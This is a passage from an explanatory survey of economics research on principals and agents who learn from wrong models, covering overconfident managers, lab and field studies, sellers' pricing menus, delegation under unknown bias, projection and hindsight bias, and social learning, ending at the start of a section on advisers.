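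Their losses differ even more than their beliefs. With k at 0.8, the overconfident manager loses 4 in every period and the underconfident one loses 0.44. Heidhues and colleagues prove for this version of the model that the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of Δ, while the loss from underconfidence is always smaller than Δ. The effect of higher stakes on an overconfident manager also holds for other forms of output that meet the condition for self-defeating learning.

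### When two errors cancel out

In some jobs overconfidence does no lasting harm. Suppose the manager chooses how hard to work instead of how much to delegate, and output depends only on her effort and the team's total ability, a + φ. If she overrates herself by 0.2, she comes to underrate her teammate by 0.2. Her estimate of the total is then correct, so she chooses the right effort.

Heidhues and colleagues prove that a manager always ends up with the best action, whatever her mistake about herself, only if ability and the fundamental affect output as a single combined quantity. She then cannot tell from her results how much each contributed. This protects her, because she does not need to know the split to choose the best action. Economists usually regard this inability as an obstacle to learning, as it was for the advertiser who could not separate base sales from the effect of her advertising.

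With delegation, how ability is divided between the manager and her teammate does matter, and she could find out that she is wrong about it. In the example, she settles on delegating 0.374 of the job, where average output matches what she expects. If she delegated half for a while, she would expect an average output of 1.44 and get 1.5. No estimate of her teammate's ability fits both averages as long as she puts her own at 1.2.

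But she has no reason to try another share, since she considers 0.374 the best. Heidhues and colleagues show that once her belief has settled, even the random variation in her results is exactly what she expects. No amount of data of the same kind would make her doubt herself.

### Giving up on a good teammate

A manager can usually do something else, such as dismissing the teammate or moving to another project. Economists have tended to associate overconfidence with starting things too readily and sticking with them too long. Heidhues and colleagues find that it can also make people quit too early.

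Suppose that the alternative is worth 1.48 per period. A manager with an accurate view of herself would stay, because she can produce 1.5 with her current teammate. The overconfident manager stays at first too, since she expects 1.655. But her expectations fall towards 1.468, and once they drop below 1.48 she leaves. She abandons a good partnership because she thinks too highly of her own part in it. (If the alternative were worth 1.55, she should never have started.)

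A manager who overrates herself may also overrate what she could achieve elsewhere, which makes her leave even sooner. She moves from one task to the next, each time blaming the new circumstances, until she ends up in a job where ability matters less. Moving may also help her overconfidence survive, because she keeps learning about new situations and learns little about herself. Heidhues and colleagues have no direct evidence for this prediction, but they note that it is consistent with findings that overconfident chief executives pursue more mergers and innovations, which are new directions.

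### Two laboratory tests

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the version with the loss function on 171 men at the University of Bonn, most of them students. The men took an IQ test and, a week later, made choices that revealed how well they thought they had done compared with the others. Seventy-nine overrated themselves, 79 underrated themselves and 13 were right. On average, the overconfident men placed themselves at the 61st percentile but belonged at the 32nd.

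They then guessed six hidden numbers between −10 and 10, with four tries at each. After each guess they saw a payoff, which was higher if they had done better on the IQ test, if the hidden number was higher, or if their guess was closer to it. The penalty for a miss, k, was 0.48. Tables showed them which combinations of test rank and hidden number would produce that payoff, so they could reconsider either one.

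All of them were told to start with zero, the best first guess. Measured from that starting point, the overconfident men were 3.7 too low on their second guess, 4.2 on their third and 4.5 on their fourth. The underconfident men were 2.8 too high on their second guess but only 1.3 too high on the next two. Those who had judged themselves correctly found the number almost at once.

In half of the rounds, the feedback after the second and third guesses was based on the first guess, so it gave no new information. In these rounds the overconfident men guessed 3.4 too low on their second guess and 3.0 too low on the next two. This is good evidence that they made their guesses worse by acting on their beliefs, as Heidhues and colleagues had predicted.

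The effect on the overconfident men was about 40 percent smaller than the theory implies. Götte and Kozakiewicz attribute this to the men lowering their opinion of themselves. By the end, the overconfident group overrated their rank by 16.5 percentile points on average, down from 29.4. The range of allowed guesses also limited the spiral. By the formula above, a man who overrated himself by 29.4 points would end up about 16 too low, but he could not guess below −10.

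Götte and Kozakiewicz repeated the experiment with 155 men whose payoffs depended on someone else's test result. Men who overrated this other person came 1.1 closer to the hidden number on their last guess than men who overrated themselves. They were also more likely to end up with a correct view of the test result (27 percent versus 18 percent). People seem to cling more firmly to a flattering belief when it is about themselves.

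An online experiment in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning* (Özyılmaz, 2023) gave people much more feedback. The 128 participants took a reasoning test and were each given a score of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 based on their rank, but were not told what it was. They then invested in a project of unknown quality over 1,000 periods, and learned after each period or group of periods how often the result had been good. Good results were more frequent the higher the participant's score and the better the project. A report gave them the best estimate of the project's quality for each score they might have, so they did not have to work it out themselves.

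Before investing, 42 of the participants were certain that their score was higher than it was. Half of the participants received feedback based on their own investments, and the other half on a fixed investment of 100. In theory, the type of feedback should matter a good deal. For example, someone might have a score of 40 but be sure it is 80, and have a project with a quality of 50, which is also the best amount to invest. They should eventually invest 39 with feedback from the fixed investment, but only 32 with feedback from their own investments.

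The overconfident participants did invest less and less relative to what was best for them, but Özyılmaz found no sign that feedback from their own investments made this worse. Many had become less sure of their high scores by the end. This change was somewhat larger in the group that saw the results of their own investments, though the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had only about twenty overconfident people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

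In both experiments, overconfident people blamed their circumstances for disappointing results, but their own reactions clearly added to the error only in the first. The circumstances were a number or a project, so neither experiment shows how people judge a colleague who can respond to the way they treat him.

### Managers with years of feedback

The participants in these experiments began to correct their view of themselves within a single session, but managers at work may take much longer. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied 239 managers who each ran one store in a food and beverage chain. Every quarter the company ranked them by profit, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review, and sent them the full table. The median bonus was 22 percent of base salary for the quarter, so they had good reason to pay attention.

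The researchers offered each manager about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of the next ranking they would be in. For the 77 managers with long enough records, they compared these predictions with those of a statistical model based on the manager's last eight rankings. Forty-eight percent of these managers predicted a better fifth than the model did, and 21 percent predicted a worse one. Managers with more than two years of experience were no more realistic than newer ones.

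Huffman and colleagues also asked the managers to recall a ranking they had received about two months earlier. The best performers remembered theirs well. Overall, 56 percent of managers remembered a rank that was too good and 24 percent one that was too bad, with an average error of more than 30 places in their favour. Those who remembered too good a rank were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the future. Faulty memory may be one reason regular feedback had not corrected the managers' overconfidence, although the data cannot show whether it caused the overconfidence.

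The overconfident managers also seemed to keep more of the work and the decisions to themselves. They tended to hire fewer assistant managers than the company's guidelines recommended. In an experiment where their pay depended on whether a worker could solve a puzzle, they were more willing to pay to choose which puzzle he got, even though the two puzzles were equally hard. Huffman and colleagues describe these findings as exploratory. They did not ask what the managers thought of their staff, so it is unclear whether the overconfident managers had come to underrate their workers.

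These managers performed no worse overall than others, though they tended to have higher profits and poorer customer service. This does not fit well with a spiral of falling results, but a manager who keeps too much of the work may also put more effort into it. *Responsibility Hoarding by Overconfident Managers* (2025) models this trade-off. A manager and an agent share the output of two tasks, one more important than the other, and the manager decides who does which. Because effort is a burden to her and she receives only part of the output, she has a selfish reason to leave the important task to the agent. If they share the output equally, a manager who judges her own ability accurately keeps the important task only if she is at least 41 percent more able than the agent. The two of them together would be better off if she kept it whenever she was the more able one.

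Suppose the manager's ability is 1.2 and the agent's is 1, the tasks have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the cost of effort is half its square. If she judges herself correctly, she hands over the important task, and their combined payoff is 0.232. If she thinks her ability is 1.5, she keeps that task and works harder at it, which raises the combined payoff to 0.337 but lowers her own from 0.139 to 0.105.

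The benefit depends on her being good at the task. If her true ability is 0.8 and she still believes it is 1.5, keeping the task lowers their combined payoff from 0.205 to 0.190. In this model too, her overconfidence can last as long as she can explain the results by underrating the agent.

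## A seller whose model of her buyers is nearly right

A manager who overrates herself does most of the damage over time, as she reacts to repeated disappointing results. A wrong view of an agent can also do damage in a single decision. *Sellers with misspecified models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017) studies a seller who draws up a list of products and prices from a slightly wrong picture of what buyers want. She is the principal because her profit depends on a choice she leaves to the buyer, who is the agent and knows his own tastes. She sets her prices once and learns nothing from her sales, so the only question is how much profit she loses through her error.

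### A menu for two kinds of buyer

In an invented example, a seller offers a basic and a full version of a program. In her model, half of her customers are small firms, half are large ones, and none needs more than one copy.

| Version | Cost to her | Value to a small firm | Value to a large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40 | 100 | 120 |
| Full | 60 | 110 | 260 |

If she could tell the firms apart, she would charge small ones 100 for the basic version and large ones 260 for the full version. Since she cannot, she has to offer every firm the same menu of versions and prices. Each firm picks the version that gives it the largest surplus of value over price. At prices of 100 and 260, a large firm would get a surplus of 20 from the basic version and nothing from the full one, so it would buy the basic one. To sell it the full version, she has to leave it a surplus of at least 20 by charging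 no more than 240.

Each buyer must like the item meant for him at least as much as any other item on the menu, a requirement economists call an incentive constraint. He must also like it at least as much as buying nothing, which is the participation constraint.

With prices of 100 and 240, she earns 60 on the basic version and 180 on the full one, or 120 on average, which is the most she can earn if her figures are right. Both constraints bind at these prices, so a small firm is indifferent between the basic version and no purchase, and a large firm is indifferent between the two versions. Any profit-maximising menu leaves buyers indifferent in this way, because she could charge more to a buyer who strictly preferred his item. Economists usually assume that indifferent buyers choose what the seller would like them to choose.

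Suppose that large firms actually value the full version at 259. Buying it would leave them a surplus of only 19, so they all buy the basic version and her average profit drops from 120 to 60. Overestimating their value by just 0.01 would have the same effect. If small firms also value the basic version at 99 instead of 100, they buy nothing, and her average profit is 30. With the right figures, she could have earned 118.50. Errors in the other direction are almost harmless. If large firms value the full version at 261, they buy it and she only misses the chance to charge 1 more.

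In Holmström's model, a small error about the agent's bias does the principal little harm, because a slightly wrong cap changes the agent's decisions only slightly. But in the seller's problem, a slightly wrong price can move half the customers to a different product.

### When a more detailed model does not help

The seller might hope to protect herself by distinguishing more sizes of firm and offering more versions. With only two versions, she loses a lot of profit when a firm switches to the one meant for smaller firms. If she distinguished a thousand sizes and made a version for each, she would lose very little when a firm took the version meant for the next size down.

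The seller's loss disappears as her model becomes more accurate if every buyer's binding constraint is local, meaning that he is indifferent only between his own item and those meant for very similar buyers. In the standard case, buyers differ in a single respect, such as size, and those who value one item more also value upgrades more. When buyers differ in several respects, some are typically indifferent between their own item and one meant for a very different customer. When such non-local constraints bind, a small error can cost the seller a lot, however detailed her model is.

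Madarász and Prat (2010) prove this with an example in *Screening with an Approximate Type Space*, an earlier version of the article. The numbers below are not from the paper. Half of the buyers want only a standard product, which they value at 100. The other half value it at 100 too, but would pay more for a version tailored to their tastes. Their tastes are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 2, and the value of a perfectly tailored version rises linearly from 100 for a buyer at 1 to 140 for a buyer at 2. A version that misses a buyer's taste by a hundredth of a point is worth 0.80 less to him. The seller has no production costs. With a perfect model, she would offer a version for every taste, priced at its full value, and earn an average of 110 per buyer.

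Suppose instead that her model contains only buyers at regular intervals along the scale, and she makes versions only for them. She charges 120 for the version meant for buyers at 1.5. A buyer at 1.51 values it at 119.60, so he buys the standard product for 100. Practically everyone else does the same, since almost nobody's taste matches a version exactly. Her average profit is 100, whether the versions are a tenth or a ten-thousandth of a point apart.

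### Giving back a share of the profit

In Madarász and Prat's remedy, the seller first works out the best menu as if her model were true. She then keeps the items but cuts each price by a fixed share, τ, of the profit she would have made on that item at the original price.

If she gives back a tenth of the profit on her software, the price of the basic version drops by 6 to 94 and that of the full version by 18 to 222. Large firms expect a surplus of 26 from the basic version and 38 from the full one, so an error of 1 in either value, or in both, no longer changes what they buy. Small firms have a surplus of 6, which also protects her against losing them. She earns 108 on average, a tenth less than she hoped for but far more than 60 or 30.

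Taking the same amount off both prices would not have this effect. If she took 10 off each version, large firms would still be indifferent between them, and an error of 1 would still lead them to buy the basic one. Her average profit would then be 50. A percentage discount would work for the software, but in other cases it could draw buyers towards items that are expensive only because they cost a lot to make.

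The reason for tying the discount to profit becomes clear from the proof that it limits the loss. Let δ be the most by which her model misstates any item's value to a buyer, and let M be the largest surplus of value over cost that any sale can create. At the original prices, the buyer in her model liked his own item at least as much as any other. A real buyer may misjudge nothing and still differ from the modelled one by δ on each of two items, so his comparison between them can differ by 2δ. If he switches to another item after the discounts, the discount on that item can be at most 2δ smaller than the discount on his own. Since each discount is τ times the item's original profit, the original profit on the item he switches to can be at most 2δ/τ lower. The discount itself costs her at most τM, which gives

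loss ≤ τM + 2δ/τ

A larger share makes switching less harmful, but she gives more away. The sum of these two losses is smallest at τ = √(2δ/M), where it equals 2√(2δM). For the software, δ is 1 and M is about 200, so the share is about a tenth and the limit on her loss is about 40.

This limit applies to the difference between her profit and what she expected under her model. Madarász and Prat apply the same argument again to show that she could have earned at most 4√(2δM) more, or 80 in the example, if she had known her buyers perfectly. Both limits approach zero as the model approaches the truth, but rather slowly. When the error shrinks to a hundredth of its size, they shrink to a tenth.

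The table applies the formula to the tailored versions.

| Distance between versions | Average profit at the model's prices | Share given back | Average profit after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.3% | 99.8 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 2.9% | 106.8 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.9% | 109.0 |

In the first row she gives away slightly more than she gains. As her model improves, a smaller share is enough to keep buyers choosing the versions closest to their tastes, and her profit approaches 110.

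Madarász and Prat also prove that any scheme of this kind needs some profit sharing. If a seller starts from the menu that is best under her model and then adjusts prices by a rule under which more profitable items do not get larger discounts, in some cases her loss never vanishes. They leave open whether a different form of profit sharing, or a scheme that does not start from the model's best menu, would do better than theirs.

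A much smaller discount is enough for the software. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, look for the menu with the highest guaranteed profit when the seller knows only how far her model may be off. They find conditions under which she needs just one item for each kind of buyer in her model, priced so that every real buyer of that kind chooses it. The kinds must rank from low to high, and the only temptation that matters for each kind must be the item meant for the next kind down. The software example meets these conditions. A small firm may value the basic version at only 99, so she charges 99 for it. A large firm may value the full version at 259 and the basic one at 121, so she charges 237 for the full version, which leaves that firm a gain of 22 from either version. This menu guarantees her an average profit of 118, and no other menu guarantees more.

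Madarász and Prat's scheme would also give her these prices if she gave back a sixtieth of her profit. Their formula sets the share at a tenth because it has to work for every problem with errors of that size, including those where buyers cannot be ranked.

Both remedies are for a seller who knows her model may be wrong. She may have simplified it on purpose, because market research is expensive or the exact solution would take too long to compute. Madarász and Prat show that the fewer kinds of buyer she distinguishes, the shorter her menu and the larger her discounts should be. A seller who was certain of her figures would see no reason to offer discounts and would bear the full cost of her error.

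### When the principal admits that she does not know the bias

A principal who delegates without payments can adjust her agent's discretion, though she has no prices to cut. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) returns to Holmström's setting and assumes that the principal knows how likely each possible bias is, but not which one her agent has.

Suppose a bias of 0.1 and a bias of 0.4 are equally likely. If the principal knew the bias, she would set the cap at 0.9 or 0.6, respectively. If she has to choose one cap c for both, the best cap satisfies (1 − c)² = 0.085, the average of the two squared biases. This gives a cap of 0.71 and an expected loss of 0.047. Knowing the bias would reduce the expected loss only to 0.042. A principal who was wrongly certain that the bias was 0.1 would set the cap at 0.9 and have an expected loss of 0.055.

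She could also offer a menu of different kinds of discretion and let the agent's choice reveal his bias. Tanner finds that the menu does not help her if her loss is the distance from her ideal, squared or raised to any higher power. A single cap is then best, whatever the possible biases and their probabilities. The cap gets tighter as larger biases become more likely.

A menu does help if large misses bother her less, for instance if her loss is simply the distance. The best single cap in the example is then 0.75. She does slightly better by letting the agent choose between two sets of permitted decisions:

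- anything from 0.1 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.75
- anything from 0.4 to 0.74

The less biased agent takes the first set because he often wants a number below 0.4. The more biased agent never wants a number that low, so he accepts a slightly lower cap to avoid the gap in the middle. The gap makes the less biased agent's decisions more erratic, which doesn't increase her average loss when her loss is the distance. Under a squared loss, it would increase her average loss by more than the lower cap reduces it.

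Tanner's principal needs to know the probability of each bias, the probability of each state, and how much she minds large misses. He and colleagues require her to know only an upper limit on the bias, but their rule is more complicated. With a limit of 0.4, the agent may always choose 0.355 but never anything between that and about 0.445. Above this gap, he may choose from a range whose ends the principal draws at random. Her expected loss is then at most 0.126 in any state, whereas with any fixed set of permitted decisions she could lose 0.16 in some state.

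If she delegates many similar decisions at once, she may not need a limit on the bias. Zhang and Zhou give the example of a school that does not know how generous a teacher is. If the school fixes the total of all the grades, the teacher cannot raise one without lowering another, so wanting to add the same amount to every grade no longer affects the grades he gives. To set the total, the school needs an independent estimate of how good the class is. The principal who relied on a biased agent to learn what her branches needed could not have used this method, because she would have set the total too high.

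Madarász and Prat's seller needs her model, including how common each kind of buyer is, and a limit on its error. She does not need to know the direction of the error. She may still be safe if the limit is too low. The discount of a tenth was meant for errors of up to 1, but the firms in the software example still choose the right version for errors of up to 6. At 7, large firms may switch to the basic version and small ones may stop buying. Tanner's principal has some protection too. If every agent she meets has a bias of 0.4, her cap of 0.71 gives her a loss of 0.079, compared with 0.075 under the right cap and 0.083 if she decided alone.

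## Evaluators who assume others know and want what they do

The seller's model of her buyers could be wrong in any direction, but people's errors about each other are often predictable because they overestimate how similar others are to them. Economists call this projection. A principal who projects her information overestimates the chance that her agent knows what she knows. If she projects her tastes, she thinks his wishes are closer to hers than they are.

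Madarász (2012), in *Information Projection*, measures the strength of the error with a number ρ between 0 and 1. If the agent has a certain piece of information with probability p, a principal who has it too believes that the probability is

(1 − ρ)p + ρ

When ρ is 0, she is right about what he knows, and when ρ is 1, she thinks he knows everything she knows. She makes no mistake about information she doesn't have.

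Taste projection works similarly. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, assume that people see someone else's cost of effort as a weighted average of their own cost (weight α) and the other person's actual cost (weight 1 − α). If a principal in Holmström's model made this mistake about the agent's ideal decision, she would think his bias was (1 − α)b, so she would always give him too much discretion. With a bias of 0.4 and an α of 0.3, she would set the cap at 0.72 instead of 0.6 and lose 0.080 instead of 0.075. At the same bias, she would do better to decide alone if α were above about 0.4.

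### Judging an expert after the fact

Madarász reviews a large body of evidence for information projection. In a 1990 experiment by Newton, people tapped out the rhythm of songs for a listener. They expected listeners to recognise about half, but the listeners recognised 2.5 percent. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) asked people how many others would spot the difference between two pictures. In fact, 20 percent spotted it. People who did not know the difference guessed about 30 percent, while those who had paid to learn it guessed 55 percent. The informed group lost money as a result, because the experimenters rewarded accurate guesses.

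Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, is another form of information projection. Madarász shows how it affects experts whose work is reviewed later. For example, a radiologist may miss a tumour on an X-ray. An evaluator who reviews the case later has newer images that show where the tumour is. Because she knows where to look, she can find it on the original X-ray, and she thinks the radiologist should have found it too.

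In an invented example, half of all radiologists are skilled. Working from the original X-ray, a skilled radiologist makes the right diagnosis 50 percent of the time and an unskilled one 30 percent. With the later images, the skilled radiologist would be right 90 percent of the time and the unskilled one 50 percent. An evaluator who projects fully judges both as if they had seen the later images.

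| Estimated chance that the radiologist is skilled | Unbiased evaluator | Evaluator who projects fully |
|---|---|---|
| After a right diagnosis | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| After a wrong diagnosis | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| On average | 50% | 35.7% |

The evaluator expects three wrong diagnoses in ten and sees six, and she blames the radiologist for each one far more than she should. Madarász proves that such an evaluator underrates experts on average, whatever her initial opinion of them, provided that better experts get better results. The more useful the later information would have been to them, the more she underrates them.

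Her opinion after a success can be wrong in either direction. In the example, she gives slightly too much credit, because the later images would have helped a skilled radiologist proportionally more. But evaluators often underestimate how much skill an invention took, because almost anyone can understand the solution once someone has found it. Madarász suggests that this leads patent officials to reject too many inventions as obvious.

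Reviewing more cases does not help the evaluator in the example. A skilled radiologist is right half the time, which is exactly what she expects of an unskilled one, so by Berk's theorem she becomes certain that he is unskilled and sees no reason in his record to doubt it. If she projects only partly, to degree ρ, she expects a success rate of 50 + 40ρ percent from a skilled radiologist and 30 + 20ρ percent from an unskilled one. In the long run, she then recognises a skilled radiologist only if ρ is below a third.

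A principal who overestimates what her agent knows may also misread his motives. In another of Madarász's examples, a host serves his guest either fish or meat. A kind host tries to serve her favourite, a selfish one serves his own, and the two types are equally likely. The host has a hint about her taste that is right two times out of three. If he serves the wrong dish, she should still think there is a 40 percent chance that he is kind. But if she assumes that he knows her taste, she concludes that he is selfish. Averaged over all possible dinners, her estimate of the chance that he is kind is 39 percent, when it is really 50 percent.

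In Holmström's model only the agent sees the state, so the principal has no information to project onto him when she sets his discretion. The error can arise if she learns the state later, as the evaluator does, or if the agent has to find out what she wants, as the host does.

### How experts protect themselves

An expert who expects such an evaluation has a reason to gather different information beforehand. Suppose the radiologist can order the later images before he makes his diagnosis. His chance of being right is then 90 or 50 percent, so the evaluator's expectations are correct, and her average estimate of the chance that he is skilled rises from 36 to 50 percent. He benefits from ordering the images even if the patient does not need them.

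With other tests, the agent is better off not having the result. An early mammogram may be hard to interpret, but once an evaluator knows where the tumour grew, she may see it clearly on the old image and blame the doctor for missing it. Without the mammogram, she could not tell whether there had been anything to see. For the same reason, a social worker might avoid phoning a foster family if the call would probably give only an ambiguous answer.

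Madarász calls information a substitute if it makes the evaluator's later information less valuable, and a complement if it makes that later information more valuable. He proves that experts who fear projection collect too many substitutes and too few complements, and that a higher chance of review makes both distortions worse. Closer monitoring, a common remedy when an agent's aims differ from his principal's, therefore adds to the problem. Reviewing successes more thoroughly than failures helps under some conditions.

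He finds support for this in research on defensive medicine. Studdert and colleagues (2005) found that a large majority of physicians ordered some unnecessary tests and avoided some useful ones to protect themselves. Kessler and McClellan found that weaker liability pressure lowered medical costs, mainly through changes in diagnosis, without lowering the overall quality of care. These findings fit the theory, but they do not show that doctors fear hindsight in particular rather than lawsuits in general.

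A principal can also be wrong about what she herself knew. Danz, Kübler and colleagues (2015) use a simple model in *On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally* to show that hindsight bias can lead to inefficient delegation. They tested this in an online experiment during the 2010 World Cup that asked people to predict results and later recall their predictions.

### Agents who expect to be misjudged

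Experts will protect themselves in this way only if they anticipate the evaluator's error. *Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2014) tested this in a laboratory experiment where the principals had better information than the agents. The principals exaggerated how far the agents should act as if they had that information too. The agents anticipated this, as shown by their estimates of the principals' beliefs and their choice of incentive schemes.

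The agents still underestimated the principals' error, and the theory behind the experiment explains why. *Projection Equilibrium* (Madarász 2013) extends information projection to situations where people respond to each other's behaviour. In the main version of the model, each person assigns probability 1 − ρ to the other's actual behaviour and probability ρ to that of an imaginary opponent who knows everything either of them knows.

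Suppose that 20 percent of agents can solve a puzzle unaided, that all of them could solve it with the principal's information, and that everyone has a ρ of 0.3. The principal predicts that 44 percent will solve it, which is 24 points too high. An agent knows that he hasn't seen her information, and he projects this knowledge onto her. He therefore assigns a probability of 0.3 to her knowing it too and correctly predicting 20 percent, and 0.7 to her predicting 44 percent, so he expects an average prediction of about 37 percent. Her overestimate is a share ρ of the gap between 20 and 100 percent, but he expects a share of only ρ(1 − ρ), so he underestimates her error by ρ² of the gap.

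The model predicts that the same number determines both errors, which an experiment can test. In *The Biases of Others*, Madarász, Danz and Wang (2018) compared how far people projected with how far they anticipated others' projection, and found that the two distributions closely matched the prediction.

Anticipating projection does not always protect people from its effects. Madarász considers partners who would all like to invest in a joint venture but are unsure whether they can trust each other. Each of them knows that her own intentions are good and exaggerates the chance that the others know it too. When they hold back, she takes this as a sign that they are not interested, although they are only as unsure as she is. In the end nobody invests, and each of them thinks she was the only one who wanted to. (The model also implies that investors can be too trusting of advisers whose incentives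 they know.)

### Predicting how much others will work

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch tested taste projection with 1,566 online participants, who counted symbols in grids that took about 75 seconds each. The researchers asked roughly 300 workers who had completed 5 grids how many more they would do for \$2, and roughly 300 others who had completed 20 how many more they would do for \$3. The fresh workers were willing to do 10.6 grids per dollar and the tired ones 6.8.

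Another 666 people did the same work and predicted the workers' average answers, earning 50 cents for each prediction within 5 grids of the truth. Two thirds made predictions after both 5 and 20 grids, and the rest only after 20.

| Who predicted | About whom | Average prediction, grids per dollar | Workers' average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh workers | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Tired | Tired workers | 6.7 | 6.8 |
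| Fresh | Tired workers | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Tired | Fresh workers | 8.4 | 10.6 |

On average, people correctly predicted how willing others were to work when both were fresh or both were tired. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers' willingness by 50 percent. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch attribute roughly half of this error to projection and half to inexperience, since fresh predictors had not yet found out how tedious the work would become. Tired predictors underestimated fresh workers' willingness by 21 percent, even though they had been fresh themselves.

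The last row of the table includes only people making their first prediction. Another group made the same prediction after overestimating the tired workers, and this group did not underestimate the fresh ones. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suspect that the group's high first guess pulled the next one up.

More convincing evidence comes from the 223 people who judged fresh workers twice. After doing 5 grids themselves, they made predictions that were accurate on average. After 20 grids, they lowered their predictions by 19 percent, and about a quarter fewer were close enough to earn the bonus. They had learned nothing new about how it felt to have done 5 grids, so the change is hard to explain except by their own tiredness.

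People also misjudged themselves. Rested workers overestimated by 30 percent how much work they would be willing to do once tired.

A rested manager who makes this mistake will give a tired employee too much to do, and she may take his slow progress for laziness. We can't tell from the experiment whether she would learn to avoid the mistake, because the predictors received no feedback until the experiment was over. In a later version of the paper, *Failures in Forecasting* (2023), Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suggest putting forecasters in a similar state to the people whose behavior they predict.

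### Two people who each think the other agrees

Feedback can make matters worse when two people learn from the same results and each assumes that the other draws the same conclusions. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, show this with a joint project. Suppose that a manager and an employee each choose how much to slack, x, and can see the output but not how much the other slacks. Output is

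y = a − θ(x₁ + x₂) + noise

where a is the team's capability and θ is the harm that slacking does. They know that θ is between 0.7 and 0.9, but not that it is 0.8. Each values output and also gets a private benefit of x − x²/2 from slacking, so the best choice is to slack by 1 minus one's estimate of θ.

Suppose both know the team's capability, but the manager estimates θ at 0.81 and the employee estimates it at 0.79. She slacks by 0.19 and he slacks by 0.21, which lowers output by 0.8 × 0.40, or 0.32. She assumes he slacks as little as she does, for a total of 0.38, so on average the results suggest to her that θ is 0.32/0.38, or 0.84. He assumes she slacks as much as he does, for a total of 0.42, so the results suggest to him that θ is 0.76. Their estimates were only 0.02 apart, but the results suggest values 0.08 apart. As their estimates diverge, each becomes more wrong about how much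 the other slacks, which drives the estimates further apart.

If their estimates were identical, they would be right about each other and would both infer 0.8. But if one is even slightly overconfident about the team's capability, they interpret the same output differently and their estimates begin to differ. Murooka and Yamamoto prove that, with any degree of projection above zero and any overconfidence, however small, the probability of their beliefs settling near the truth is zero. There is still a Berk–Nash equilibrium in which both are nearly right, but it is unstable. Random variation in output moves them away from it, and their own inferences then move them further away.

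If each understood the other's view of the team's capability, the same small overconfidence would do little harm, and both would end up close to the truth.

In the example, one person's estimate ends up at 0.7 and the other's at 0.9. Average output is 0.10 higher than one of them expects and 0.14 lower than the other expects. Murooka and Yamamoto acknowledge that people who are repeatedly surprised might start to question their model. They are therefore more confident that beliefs will not stay near the truth than that beliefs will stay at these extremes.

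In a 2026 revision, Murooka and Yamamoto state the result for a class of games, with applications including air pollution, lobbying and competition between two firms that choose how much to produce. The result does not hold for every joint project. If the example is changed slightly so that output is a + θ(x₁ + x₂) plus noise, where x is now effort and costs each person x²/2, each person's best effort equals their estimate of θ. With estimates of 0.81 and 0.79, total effort is 1.60 and adds 1.28 to output. The person with the higher estimate thinks total effort is 1.62 and infers that θ is 0.79, while the other infers 0.81. Each moves towards the other's view, and the disagreement disappears.

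The two cases differ in how people act on a high estimate of θ. Someone who thinks slacking is very harmful slacks less, so she underestimates how much slacking there is. She then explains the poor output by raising her estimate of the harm slacking does. Someone who thinks effort is very productive works harder, so she overestimates the total effort. Output is then lower than she expects, and she lowers her estimate.

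### Learning from what others choose

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, had already found that small errors about other people can prevent learning, though for a different reason. In their model, each member of a large population receives one private hint about an unknown, such as a product's quality. They then learn only from others' choices, which depend on tastes as well as beliefs. People who know how tastes vary in the population eventually learn the true quality, but if they are even slightly wrong about this variation, they may all become certain of one particular quality level, regardless of the true one.

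For example, suppose that quality and tastes both range from 0 to 1, that tastes are evenly spread, and that people buy if their taste and the quality they expect add up to more than 1. If everyone believes that the quality is 0.7, the 30 percent with tastes below 0.3 do not buy. But people slightly underestimate how much tastes vary, so they expect only 29 percent not to buy. They conclude that the quality must be a little below 0.7. Fewer people then buy, and again slightly fewer than expected, so everyone's estimate drops again. It keeps falling until it reaches 0.5, where the expected and actual shares are equal. A belief that started at 0.3 would rise to 0.5 in the same way.

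Nothing stops this drift, because by then people are getting no new information about the product itself. Frick and colleagues describe this learning as "decoupled" from the truth. Other errors about the population lead to different beliefs. For example, people who underestimate how many recommendations are fake end up much too optimistic.

The manager who overrates herself does not have this problem, because her results depend directly on her teammate's true ability. Frick and colleagues point out that slight overconfidence therefore leaves her approximately right. Their own result also disappears if people keep receiving private information about the product. A principal who observes an agent's results is thus less exposed to this error than one who hires him because other principals do.

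The number of possibilities people consider also matters. If the buyers in the example thought the quality could only be 0.3 or 0.7, they would expect 71 percent of people not to buy in the first case and 29 percent in the second. When they saw that 30 percent did not buy, they would correctly stay with 0.7. Frick and colleagues prove that with a limited number of possibilities, errors below a certain size do no harm, but this size shrinks towards zero as the number of possibilities grows. They argue that a consumer protection agency may therefore do better to publish vague rather than precise information about a product.

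## Clients who misread an adviser's motives, from analysts to chatbots

A principal often makes the decision herself and asks the agent only for advice. An investor reads an analyst's report and then decides whether to buy the share. If she wrongly thinks the analyst is impartial, his bias still affects her decision. Economists first studied such clients with financial advisers in mind. In 2026, cognitive scientists applied similar reasoning to people who consult chatbots.

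### A client who knows the bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the benchmark. As in Holmström's model, there is a state s and a bias b, but the agent can only send a message, and the principal chooses the number.

Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.1 and the client knows it. If she believed exact reports, he would add 0.1 to each. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add more, and so on. She can therefore believe only a vague report. At best, he tells her whether s is below or above 0.3, and she chooses the average of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When s is exactly 0.3, his ideal is 0.4, halfway between her two choices, so he has no reason to lie on either side of the boundary.

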